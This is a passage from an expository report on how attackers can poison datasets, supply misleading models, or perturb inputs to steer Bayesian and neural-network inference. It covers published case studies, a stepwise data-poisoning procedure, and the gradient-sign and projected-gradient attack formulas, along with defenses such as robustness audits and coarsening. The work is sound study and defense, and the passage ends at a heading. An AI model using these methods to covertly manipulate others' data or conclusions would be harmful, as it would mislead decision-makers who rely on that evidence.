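The attacker can estimate both averages by sampling. It draws many values of θ from the weighted posterior and many from the target, calculates how probable each value makes the record, and subtracts one average from the other. Few realistic posteriors have a usable formula, so statisticians draw samples from them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, and an attacker can do the same. If the KL divergence were taken in the opposite direction, the attacker would also need to calculate the target's density, which it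 may not be able to do.

A full attack then runs as follows:

1. Start with every weight at 1 and allow fractions.
2. Sample from the current weighted posterior and from the target, and estimate the slopes.
3. Move the weights a small step downhill, then bring them back within the budget if they have gone over it.
4. Repeat until the objective stops improving.
5. Round the weights to whole numbers without exceeding the budget.

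Convexity guarantees that the best fractional weights can be found under some technical conditions, but rounding them can make the solution worse. In a simulation with 100 records, rounding did so much damage at large budgets that allowing more changes made some attacks less effective. Carreau and colleagues therefore also tried changing one record at a time and re-estimating the slopes after each change. Their simplest method estimates the slopes once, on the original data, and uses the whole budget on the records with the steepest slopes. It was the least effective at matching the target, because which records are best to change depends on the posterior, and the posterior moves during the attack.

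### The microcredit trial

Carreau and colleagues tested these methods on a dataset of 404 house prices in Boston. The attacker wanted the number of rooms to seem irrelevant to the price. Thirty changes cut the estimated effect of a room from 3.2 to 0.8 and barely affected the estimated effect of a house's age. The attack mainly deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few.

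The most striking example uses a trial of small loans in Mexico, which randomly assigned 16,560 businesses to either have access to microcredit or be in a control group. On the original data, the estimated effect on profit has a posterior mean of −4.71 and a standard deviation of 6.02, which gives no reason to expand the program. After 20 deletions and duplications, or 0.12 percent of the data, the mean is 6.28 and the 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.02 to 12.43, meaning that the receiver assigns a 95 percent probability to the true effect being in that range. A policymaker who looks only at whether the interval includes zero would now conclude that microcredit raises profits.

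However, the original estimate was fragile. Its standard deviation was larger than the effect, and Carreau and colleagues point out that deleting a single extreme business from the treated group moves the estimate well towards positive values. The interval after the attack also only barely excludes zero.

That extreme business shows a drawback of the KL objective. When the attacker could make only one change and had a modest target, the attack deleted a different record, which raised the mean only to −3.67. Deleting the extreme business would have moved the estimated effect of microcredit closer to the target, but it would also have changed the receiver's estimate of how much profits vary, and the KL divergence penalizes any departure from the target. The attack deleted that business only when the target effect was large enough to outweigh this side effect.

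### Targeting one average or one decision

An attacker that cares about one number shouldn't have to specify everything else the receiver will believe. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, remove this requirement by replacing KL divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy. This compares two distributions by the largest difference between their averages over a chosen family of functions. If the attacker picks a short list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, the squared discrepancy becomes

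Σ (receiver's average of hⱼ − attacker's target for hⱼ)²

For example, h could be the effect of microcredit, with a target of 5. The rest of the posterior can then end up anywhere.

The attacker again needs to know how each record's weight affects the objective. The posterior average of h changes with the weight of record i at a rate equal to

covariance of h(θ) and log P(xᵢ given θ)

under the current weighted posterior. A record pulls the average up if the values of θ that make h large also make that record more probable. Samples from the posterior are enough to estimate this too.

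The same method can target a decision. A receiver that maximizes expected utility chooses the action with the highest average utility under its posterior, so the attacker only has to make that the action the attacker prefers. The attacker sets the target slightly past the point where the decision flips, to leave a safety margin.

With this flexibility, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be convex. A posterior average can rise and fall in complicated ways as the weights change, so the objective may have several local minima, and a downhill search may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Naveiro and colleagues can guarantee only that the search approaches a point where no small permitted change would help, and only if the sampling error shrinks as the search goes on. If an attack fails, a better one may therefore still exist.

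Targeting a single number also has side effects. In a simulation with 200 records and two correlated predictors, the attacker wanted to reduce one coefficient from about 2 to 0. Making 100 changes achieved this but also moved the other coefficient from about −0.8 to 0.7. When the attacker instead specified a full target posterior, the first coefficient fell only to about 0.5, while the second stayed close to its original value, at −0.6.

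An attacker can also make the receiver less certain without changing the estimate much. In a variation on the same simulation, 100 changes roughly quadrupled the standard deviation of the receiver's belief about the coefficient, while the mean stayed within 0.15 of its original value.

### Soil samples and radon

Naveiro and colleagues applied their method to 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. A regulator wants to know whether frequently flooded sites contain more zinc, after allowing for distance from the river, elevation and other factors. On the original data, the estimated flooding effect is 0.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.18 to 0.66. An imaginary developer who wants to build on the flood plain deletes 20 samples, and the estimate falls to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

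Naveiro and colleagues don't express this shift in nats, so this report's author calculated it by treating both posteriors as normal distributions with the published means and intervals. The KL divergence of the attacked posterior from the original is about 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits (about 4.0 nats in the opposite direction). The same calculation for the microcredit trial gives 1.9 nats, or 2.8 bits. The soil attack changed the receiver's beliefs more, even though only the microcredit attack reversed the sign of the estimate, because the receiver had been much surer of the original soil result.

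The developer could not have found these 20 samples just by picking the ones that most obviously supported a flooding effect. Naveiro and colleagues ranked every sample by that standard and deleted the top 20, but the median estimate fell only to 0.27 and the whole interval stayed above zero. The optimized attack lowered the median to 0.04, and only 8 of its 20 deletions were among those top 20. The effect of deleting one sample depends on which others remain. Facts interact in a similar way in selective disclosure, which makes it hard to compute.

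In their radon example, the attacker aims to change a decision. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and the data cover 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties. A regulator must decide whether to require radon protection, which costs $2,000, in a new home in Lake County. The regulator estimates the expected health cost of doing nothing at $2,188, so it requires protection. A developer who wants to avoid the expense deletes 7 homes from the data, none of them in Lake County. The expected health cost falls to $1,976, and the regulator decides to do nothing.

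Six deletions were not enough to reverse the decision in Naveiro and colleagues' tests. They chose Lake County because its expected cost was already close to the threshold, and the attack changed that cost by less than 10 percent. The example therefore doesn't show that seven deletions would reverse a typical decision.

### Why some posteriors are easy to move

Twenty businesses can outweigh more than 16,000 because an average is sensitive to extreme values even in a large sample. Suppose 8,000 businesses received loans, and one of them made 40,000 less than the group's average. Deleting it would raise that average by 5, which is more than the size of the original estimate.

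When the receiver fits a straight line to the data, a record's pull on the slope also depends on its position. With a weak prior, giving record i slightly more weight changes the slope at the rate

(distance above the line) × (xᵢ − average x) / Σ (x − average x)²

A record whose x value is far from the average has high leverage, so it moves the slope a lot if it is also far from the line. This is why the attacks on house prices targeted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few.

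The formula also explains why noisy data are easier to attack. If every record lies close to the line, deleting or copying any of them has little effect. Carreau and colleagues confirmed this by simulating datasets of 100 records with a true slope of 0.3 and allowing 10 changes. The attack had almost no effect when there was very little noise, but it reduced the estimated slope to about 0.05 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

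Correlated predictors create another weakness. If two predictors usually rise and fall together, the data show their combined effect clearly but provide little evidence of how to divide it between them. An attacker can therefore raise one coefficient and lower the other without contradicting many records, as happened in the simulation with 200 records.

The radon attack worked through partial pooling. A county with few measurements can't support a reliable estimate on its own, so the model makes each county's estimate a compromise between its own homes and a pattern fitted to the whole state, including the link between radon and uranium in the soil. This usually makes the estimates more accurate, but it also lets a deletion in one county affect all the others. About $173 of the fall in Lake County's expected cost came from a lower estimate of its typical radon level. Another $46 came from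 a lower estimate of how much homes vary, which matters because a few homes with very high radon account for much of the expected cost. (These two figures come from a slightly simplified calculation of the cost.)

### Altering the values

An attacker who can change the numbers in a record has more options than one who can only delete or copy it. Naveiro and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday that extends posterior attraction to this case. That paper covers a family of models in which the prior and posterior have the same mathematical form and the data affect the posterior only through a few totals.

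A simple member of this family shows how dangerous small alterations can be. Suppose a receiver estimates an average from n measurements, each with standard deviation σ, and starts with a very weak prior. Its posterior has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If the attacker adds a small amount δ to every measurement, the estimate also moves by δ, which is

δ × √n / σ

posterior standard deviations. With 10,000 measurements and a δ of one-twentieth of σ, the estimate moves by five posterior standard deviations, a KL divergence of 12.5 nats, or 18 bits. Nobody could spot such a small change by looking at one measurement. More data make the problem worse, because the receiver becomes more confident while the error stays the same size.

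*Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues, 2024) studies a receiver that uses an existing model to infer unknown quantities from known ones. Together, the quantities follow a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several variables. The attacker alters the known values to move the receiver's beliefs as far as possible, without aiming for a particular conclusion, while keeping the altered values plausible under the model.

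In a model of this kind, the receiver's uncertainty depends on which quantities it observes but not on their values. Changing those values therefore shifts the estimate without changing its uncertainty. For a single unknown quantity, the KL divergence in nats is half the square of the shift in the estimate, measured in posterior standard deviations.

In one of their examples, a model infers house prices in four Arizona counties from prices in the other eleven. The attacker may change each known price by at most $15,000. The estimate for Cochise County rises from $45,000 to $75,000, and the estimate for Apache County falls from $109,000 to $77,000. The KL divergence is about 255 nats, or 368 bits, which is equivalent to moving a single estimate by more than 22 standard deviations. This figure reflects the model's overconfidence as well as the attacker's skill, since random changes within the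 same limits produced 109 nats. The model treats monthly prices as independent, which Caballero and colleagues acknowledge is probably unwise.

In another example, a lender estimates the interest rate for a loan from seven facts about the borrower and the loan, and the attacker may change each fact by up to 10 percent. The attack lowers the estimated rate from 12.7 to 12.1 percent, but the KL divergence is only 0.007 nats because the model's original estimate was very uncertain. Over many loans, the lower rate could still cost a lender a lot of money.

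### False reports in a network

A receiver often learns from other receivers as well as from its own data. *Social Learning Under Inferential Attacks* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2020) considers a network whose members try to find out which of two hypotheses is true. In every round, each member observes a private signal, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and shares the result with its neighbors. It then takes a weighted average of its own log belief and those of its neighbors.

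Malicious members follow the same procedure but interpret their own signals with false likelihoods. They don't know which hypothesis is true either, but their signals tend to favor the true one, so they can push the network toward the false one by treating evidence for each hypothesis as evidence for the other.

Ntemos and colleagues prove that everyone in the network eventually becomes certain of the wrong hypothesis if

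Σ over honest members (influence × true evidence per round) < Σ over malicious members (influence × false evidence per round)

and certain of the right one if the inequality is reversed. The evidence is the average weight of evidence from a member's signal, and influence is a measure of how central the member is. The result assumes that the network is connected and has no way of detecting false reports.

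Their simulations had 11 honest members and 4 malicious ones. When signals were right 80 percent of the time, an honest member gained an average of 1.2 bits of evidence per round. A malicious member could treat each signal as almost conclusive for the wrong side, adding about 6 bits of false evidence per round. If all 15 had equal influence, the malicious members would add about 24 bits per round and the honest members about 13, and in the simulations the network did reach the wrong conclusion.

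With signals that were right 95 percent of the time, the same calculation gives the honest members 42 bits and the malicious ones 36. As expected, the members of the simulated network found the truth when their connections were random. But when they all communicated through a malicious central member, its extra influence misled everyone.

Ntemos and colleagues prove that a single malicious member can design false likelihoods that mislead the network whichever hypothesis is true, if the member's signals are informative and it knows how much evidence the honest members gain under each hypothesis. This works because nothing in the model stops a member from claiming extremely strong evidence.

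### What the attacker needs to know

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the receiver's data and model. To attack a decision, the attacker must also know how the receiver values the possible outcomes. Knowing the exact prior seems less important when data are plentiful. In the Boston example, Carreau and colleagues designed attacks using one prior and tried them on receivers with another. The estimated effect of an extra room still fell from above 3 to below 1.

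A strong prior gave some protection. When the receiver had a narrow prior centered on 3, the attacks reduced the estimate only to 1.4–1.6, compared with 0.4–0.8 for receivers with weaker priors. But 3 was close to the estimate from the clean data. A strong prior centered on the wrong value would make the receiver's estimate just as hard to correct.

Caballero and colleagues suggest that keeping a model's parameters secret could be a defense, but their results are mixed. In the loan example, an attacker whose beliefs about the model were right on average but uncertain caused less disruption than random changes did. In the Arizona example, a similar attacker did as much damage as one that knew the model exactly. Attackers with mistaken beliefs about the Arizona model caused between 38 and 310 nats of disruption.

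All the attacks also assume a naive receiver. In the coin example, a receiver that knows there were 100 tosses will notice that the edited record contains only 79, and it can restore the missing tails if it knows that the attacker deletes only tails. An attacker can keep the total unchanged by copying one record for each one it deletes, but then the receiver may notice the duplicates. Carreau and colleagues consider removing duplicates a weak defense, because many real datasets contain genuine duplicates and the attacker can use deletions alone.

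The case studies are demonstrations on public data, and nobody is known to have tampered with these datasets. They show what an attacker with full access could do, but give little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

### Audits and other defenses

Analysts can also use the mathematics of these attacks to check their own conclusions. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (first released in 2020) ask how few records an analyst would have to drop to change a result. Their method uses the full dataset to score each record's influence, then estimates the result without the most influential records. If dropping 20 records out of 16,560 would reverse the conclusion, readers should know that before they act on it.

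Naveiro and colleagues point out that this is essentially the one-shot attack, which ranks the records once and never updates the ranking. In the soil example, that attack failed to remove the flooding effect even with 40 deletions, while better methods nearly removed it with 20. An audit that ranks the records only once can therefore make a result look safer than it is. Recomputing the scores as records are deleted is slower, because each round needs new posterior samples, but it gives a more realistic test.

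An audit also can't reveal whether someone has already tampered with the data. The auditor can test how removing more records from the edited dataset would change the result, but this doesn't recover the records an attacker deleted. A fragile result doesn't imply an attack either, since the original microcredit data also gave fragile results. To detect tampering, the receiver needs something the attacker couldn't edit, such as an independent copy of the data or a record count taken when the data were collected.

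Another approach is to limit how much any one record can matter. Suppose that no record can change the log-odds between any two values of θ by more than c. Then B deletions or copies can change the log-odds of any claim about θ by at most

B × c

This follows from Chan and Darwiche's bound, because the edits multiply the probability of each value of θ by factors whose logarithms differ by at most B × c. In the coin example, c is 1 bit, so an attacker needs at least 21 changes to overcome 20.8 bits of evidence.

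Many standard models have no such limit. Under a normal distribution, a record ten standard deviations from its expected value has a log-likelihood 50 nats lower than a record at that value. Robust likelihoods penalize extreme records less. Under a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the penalty for a record ten scale units away is about 8 nats. A model like this would probably have made the microcredit estimate less dependent on a few extreme businesses. It would do little against an attacker who adds a tiny amount to every measurement, because none of the altered records looks extreme.

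A cap on evidence would also help in the network example. An honest member whose signal is right 80 percent of the time can get a likelihood ratio of at most 4 from it. If no member could claim a higher ratio, each malicious member could add only 1.2 bits of false evidence per round, and four of them could no longer outweigh 11 honest members with equal influence. However, any cap also makes the receiver discount evidence that really is strong.

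The most direct defense is to include the attacker in the model. The receiver then considers every dataset that might have existed before the tampering:

P(θ given seen data) ∝ P(θ) × Σ P(original data given θ) × P(seen data given original data)

The last factor describes what the attacker would do with each original dataset. If this description is accurate, the receiver becomes strategic and discounts the evidence correctly. This is hard because the receiver must guess the attacker's aims and budget, and the number of possible original datasets can be enormous. Naveiro and colleagues report that existing Bayesian defenses of this kind deal with changes to a single input at prediction time, and that nobody has yet extended them to poisoned datasets.

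## Supplying the model used to interpret the evidence

An attacker who edits a dataset needs access to it and can be caught if someone kept a copy of the original. A sender who only explains the data avoids both problems. The receiver can check every record and find nothing wrong, because the sender has changed only the likelihoods the receiver uses to interpret the records.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call this model persuasion. In their theory, a model is a complete set of likelihoods. The sender and receiver see the same data, the sender proposes a model, and the receiver compares it with the default model it would otherwise use. It adopts whichever fits better, where

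fit = Σ P(h) × P(data given h, under the model)

The fit is the probability that the model and the receiver's prior together give to the data. This receiver is naive in that it can judge models but doesn't invent them, and it ignores that the sender saw the data before choosing a model.

### A false pattern that beats the truth

An investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially thinks every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The entrepreneur's true success rate is the same for every startup, but the sender claims that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups matter.

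With this flat prior, a particular sequence of s successes and f failures has probability s! × f! / (s + f + 1)!, and the forecast for the next startup is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

| Model | Fit | Forecast of success |
|---|---|---|
| One rate throughout (true) | 1/60, or 1.7% | 4/7, or 57% |
| New rate after the second failure (false) | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3% | 4/5, or 80% |

The false model fits five times better, so the investor adopts it. It fits this much better partly because the sender picked the date of the change after seeing the results. If the investor had instead started with even odds that a change had occurred, and considered all four possible dates equally likely, the models with a change would have fit only 2.3 times better on average, and the forecast would have been 70 percent.

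Records that favor the sender, like this one, are fairly common. Five startups can produce 32 different records. If each occurs as often as the true model predicts, a sender who can only say "this time is different" can inflate the forecast 37 percent of the time. This figure counts ties in the sender's favor, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam do.

### Better fit, less movement

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's second example shows what limits the sender. Pat thinks a mutual fund has a 20 percent chance of being good and will invest if that rises to at least 50 percent. Pat's default model is that 75 percent of good funds and 25 percent of bad ones had high returns last year. This fund had high returns, so Pat's belief that it is good rises to 43 percent.

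A broker would like to claim that only good funds get high returns. Pat would reject this as too good to be true, because good funds are rare and the claim gives high returns a probability of only 20 percent, compared with 35 percent under Pat's own model. The broker's best acceptable claim is that all good funds and 18.75 percent of bad ones get high returns. This fits the high returns exactly as well as Pat's model does and raises Pat's belief that the fund is good to 57 percent, so Pat invests.

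The general limit is the cap on a single message, with the model's fit as the message's probability:

P(H given data) ≤ P(H) / fit

The proposed model must fit at least as well as the default, so the sender can never raise a belief above

P(H) / (fit of the default model)

For Pat, this limit is 0.20/0.35, or 57 percent. If Pat's prior were 10 percent, the limit would be 33 percent and no model could persuade him. The investor is far more vulnerable to persuasion because the true model's fit is only 1/60. A sender could multiply some of the investor's probabilities by 60, and could raise the forecast to 99 percent if the investor were willing to consider any model at all.

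Receivers are therefore easiest to persuade about data they find hard to explain. A long, noisy record is improbable even under the true model, so more data can help the sender if the data are open to interpretation. Data with only one plausible reading make the receiver harder to mislead, and with enough such data the sender cannot keep the receiver believing something false.

Competition between senders doesn't reliably help the receiver. A model that makes the data certain under every hypothesis has the best possible fit, 1, and leaves the receiver's belief at the prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if the receiver will consider any model, two or more competing senders can always end up in an equilibrium where the receiver learns nothing from the data. Even an honest sender may need a false model to defend a true conclusion, because a rival's model could fit the data better than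 the true one.

All this depends on the receiver judging models by how well they fit the evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite psychological research suggesting that people like explanations that fit, but they do not test this assumption. They find broadly similar results for receivers who average over models or demand a better fit from biased senders.

### Trust in the source

A sender may need to change only one of the receiver's background beliefs, rather than replace their whole model. Suppose Ben and Clara both give a claim even odds, and a source reports that it is true. They agree that a reliable source would be right 80 percent of the time and a misleading one 20 percent. Ben is 90 percent sure that the source is reliable, so he expects it to be right 74 percent of the time, and his belief in the claim rises to 74 percent. Clara thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the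 source is reliable, so her belief falls to 26 percent. The same report gives Ben 1.5 bits of evidence for the claim and Clara 1.5 bits against it.

Clara's belief falls only because she thinks the source is wrong more often than right. If she thought it was uninformative, the report would not change her belief.

A sender who wants to persuade Clara should therefore raise her trust first. Suppose the source makes three unrelated statements that she is already 90 percent sure are true. A reliable source is 2.85 times as likely as a misleading one to make each statement, so together the three raise her trust from 10 percent to 72. The report that would have lowered her belief to 26 percent now raises it to 63. If Clara were a strategic receiver, she would consider whether a misleading source might also say agreeable things to win her over.

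In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia argue that persuasion often depends on aligning background beliefs like these, and that conceding a point is one way to do it. In their simplest model, evidence affects trust in a source, and trust affects belief in the claim. If one person's trust moves towards another's, they will disagree less about the claim. However, this model can't explain why the same evidence would move two people in opposite directions, because the evidence either raises trust for both of them or lowers it for both. To explain that, a model needs trust to change what the evidence means, as it does for Ben and Clara.

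In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) looked for this pattern in 3,051 discussions on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to any reply that changes their mind. A language model forecast whether each discussion would end in a badge, and an AI-assisted process labeled which of ten rhetorical strategies the replies used. Conceding a point was the strongest positive predictor of a badge, with a regression coefficient of +0.86, followed by empathy at +0.39. The coefficients were negative for logical reasoning and evidence (−0.16), challenging assumptions (−0.37) and changing the subject (−0.48).

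These are only correlations. People may concede more when they already nearly agree, and humans checked few of the labels. The forecasts were meant to account for the rest of the conversation, but they scored slightly worse than a simple reference forecast even after adjustment. The study didn't measure trust. Replies that tried to establish the writer's credibility had no statistically significant advantage over others (+0.07), which fits poorly with an explanation based on trust in the source.

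An experiment in Bhui and Gershman's *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages* gives better evidence that background beliefs matter. It used a version of the car rental company Avis's slogan, which said that it tried harder because it was number two. Second place usually suggests lower quality, but not if the leader bought its popularity with advertising. The 1,711 participants in the analysis read about two fictional rental companies before seeing the message. Some read that richer companies could advertise more, and others that both companies advertised about equally. The share who said the message made them more likely to choose the second-place company was 10 percentage points lower in the equal-advertising group. The researchers assigned these background facts at random, so the facts probably caused the difference, although the choice was hypothetical.

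### Bayesian brittleness

In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove that, under certain conditions, an arbitrarily small difference in the model is enough to reverse a conclusion. They call this brittleness.

In their example, measurements fall between 0 and 1, and an unknown quantity θ determines whether they tend to be low or high. All values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first. The receiver sees one measurement, 0.5, and wants to estimate the average. The original model treats high and low values symmetrically, so the estimate is 0.5.

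The model can be changed to make measurements in a narrow interval around 0.5 a billion times less probable whenever θ is below 0.999. The interval only has to be wider than the measurement's margin of error, so with a precise instrument the original and changed models make almost identical predictions. But because the actual measurement fell in that interval, the new model nearly rules out values of θ below 0.999, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. A similar change could move it to nearly 0.

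The general theorem measures the difference between two models by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Its main condition is that the probability of any particular reading shrinks to zero as measurements become more precise, which holds for most models of continuous quantities. Under this condition, models within any given distance, however small, can produce estimates across the whole range the prior allowed once the measurements are precise enough. This holds for any number of measurements.

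A second theorem covers a receiver that fixes finitely many features of its prior, such as its beliefs about the average and the spread, and leaves infinitely many open. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) contrast this with the well-known result that conclusions are robust if the possible priors differ in only finitely many ways.

Brittleness does not affect simple problems with a few possible outcomes. Suppose a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the unfair coin is then 91 percent, and small errors in the number of coins or their fairness barely change this.

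### Which models count as close

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, object that the extreme models have notches exactly where the data fell. They argue that nobody would know where to put the notches before seeing the data or believe in them afterwards. Owhadi and colleagues reply that this kind of sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst case given the data, so the objection would rule out all such analysis.

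Wallstrom and Higdon's point is convincing when a statistician chooses a model in good faith, but a persuader has seen the data and can put the notch wherever it helps. A receiver that judges models by fit would still reject the notched model, which fits about 800,000 times worse than the original.

The sender could do better by adding a spike to the model. Suppose the sender keeps the original model but, for values of θ above 0.999, moves 1 percent of the probability into a tiny interval around 0.5. If the instrument can locate the measurement within an interval one ten-millionth wide, the new model fits about 240 times better than the original and makes the receiver 99.6 percent sure that θ is above 0.999. Checking the fit doesn't protect the receiver here, because any exact reading was extremely improbable under the original model, so the receiver has to ask why anyone would have expected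 a spike there.

Coarse measurements protect against this. If the instrument reads only to the nearest tenth, the same spike leaves the probability that θ is above 0.999 at about 0.02 percent. Evans, reviewing a later paper by Owhadi and Scovel, argues that all real data are coarse to some degree because every instrument has limited accuracy. On this view, continuous models are convenient approximations, so a paradox that disappears when everything is finite comes from the mathematics. Evans also suggests that the set of priors may be too large to be informative.

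The numbers partly support Evans. When a receiver has fixed its beliefs about the first k moments (the averages of x, x² and so on) and sees one measurement with margin of error δ, Owhadi and colleagues show that some allowed prior puts the estimated average at or arbitrarily close to

1 − 4e × (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

or higher. For this to guarantee an estimate of 0.9, δ must be about one millionth if k is 1, and about 10^−44 if k is 10. Brittleness could appear at lower precision, since this is only a lower bound.

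*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) reaches a more reassuring conclusion: sufficiently small changes to the model have only small effects on the posterior. It measures the size of a change differently. Total variation compares the models' predictions over all possible data, so a narrow notch barely affects it. The 2019 paper compares the models' log-likelihoods for the observed data, averaged over the prior, and by this measure the notch is a huge change.

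The paper also gives a guarantee for changes to the prior. If a sender replaces a fraction ε of the receiver's prior with anything at all, the posterior probability of any claim changes by at most

2ε / Z

where Z is the average likelihood of the data under the original prior, divided by the highest likelihood. With ε at 1 percent and Z at 0.5, the limit is 4 percentage points. With Z at 0.01, the limit is above 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing. Z is small when the data favor a few hypotheses strongly, so the guarantee is weakest when the data are most informative.

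Owhadi and colleagues see this as a basic conflict between learning and robustness. If every model assigns the data the same probability, a small change cannot mislead the receiver, but the receiver also cannot learn. Suppose each model can differ from a reference model by up to 1 percent in the probability it assigns to each data point. Two models can then differ by a factor of about 1.02 per point, or 7.3 after 100 points. That is enough to move a belief from 50 percent to 88 percent.

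### Reading the data less exactly

Owhadi and colleagues suggest that coarser models may be safer than very detailed ones. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, keep the model but make the receiver treat the data as approximate. Instead of assuming that the model produced exactly these data, the receiver assumes only that it produced something close to them. In practice, this roughly means raising the likelihood to the power

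1 / (1 + n/α)

where n is the number of data points and α depends on how much error the receiver wants to tolerate. However large n gets, the data then count as at most α points.

Suppose a fair coin appears to land heads 51 percent of the time because of a recording error. The receiver starts with even odds that the coin is fair and, if it isn't, considers every bias equally likely. After 100,000 tosses, ordinary updating leaves about a 1 in 2 million chance that the coin is fair. A receiver that tolerates errors of about two percentage points sets α to 1,250 and is 96 percent sure that the coin is fair. If the coin appears to land heads 56 percent of the time, the same receiver eventually decides it is biased.

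This also limits an attacker who adds a tiny amount to every measurement, because the receiver's confidence in the error no longer keeps growing as data accumulate. But the receiver also never becomes certain of the truth, even when the data are perfectly accurate.

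## How adversarial examples fool neural classifiers

Unlike the receivers discussed so far, a neural image classifier has no explicit hypotheses or likelihoods. It turns an image directly into probabilities, and an attacker can change its answer with changes to the image that are too small for a person to notice.

### What a classifier computes

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the classifier as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative sums to zero, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer gives each class c a score z_c, and the network converts the scores into probabilities:

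P(c given x) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

The sum runs over all the classes. The difference between two classes' scores is therefore the log-odds between them, in nats.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually −log P(correct class). To choose each adjustment, it uses an algorithm called backpropagation to find the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker with a copy of the network can keep the weights fixed, use the same algorithm to find how the loss depends on each of the image's 150,528 numbers, and change those numbers to increase the loss.

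### Following the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ J the gradient with respect to the image. Each pixel value changes by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so ε is the perturbation budget.

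Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled it "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. After a change with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, GoogLeNet labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence. The log-odds of "panda" fell by at least 7.6 bits, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

Besides the classifier in the panda example, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a type of network that normally misreads about 1 percent of handwritten digits. When they altered the digits with an ε of 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the network misread 89.4 percent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. People can still read digits altered by this much.

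A single step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack, takes many smaller steps:

x_(t+1) = Π [x_t + α × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_t, y))]

α is the size of each step, and Π pulls any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Researchers commonly set ε to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and to 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some limit the total distance instead, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

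Attackers usually repeat the search from several random starting points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that these searches often end with similar losses, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they come close to the highest loss possible within the limit on the size of the change. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker changes the image to lower the loss for that label. An attacker without a copy of the network can develop the image on a substitute network, because an image that fools one network often fools others.

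### Many small changes in high dimensions

Why do such small changes work? Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the way they add up. Suppose the log-odds between two classes were simply a weighted sum of the n numbers in the image, with weights of average size m. The fast gradient sign method would then shift the log-odds by

ε × m × n

With an ε of 0.007, an m of 0.01 and 150,528 numbers, the log-odds shift by 10.5 nats, which multiplies the odds by more than 37,000. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the log-odds by only about 0.03 nats.

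Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, are close enough to them for the same attack to work. Later evidence counts against a strict version of this claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that attacks using many small steps beat those using one large step by more than they should if networks were nearly linear.

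The theory is still developing even for classifiers that are actually linear. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) distinguish between attacks that leave the correct answer unchanged and mistakes due to limited data. They find that the effect of adding parameters depends on the setting and on how one measures vulnerability.

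Other theorists have proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class spreads widely enough over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that three collections of images do not meet this condition. Each class occupies a tiny fraction of the space, and that fraction shrinks at least exponentially as the resolution rises. When they put their estimates into one of the theorems, the lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, so the theorem does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist for these images.

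Attacks still got easier at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, some with defenses, on the same pictures at four resolutions. For one undefended network that identified vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90 percent of images was ten times smaller at 400 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64. Each pixel value had to change by about a third as much on average, but there were 39 times as many values, so the total distance roughly doubled. Higher resolution helped an attacker who wanted each change to be invisible, but not one with a fixed limit on total distance. The paper leaves open whether the trend comes from geometry, the images, or the design of the networks.

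### Bits of control

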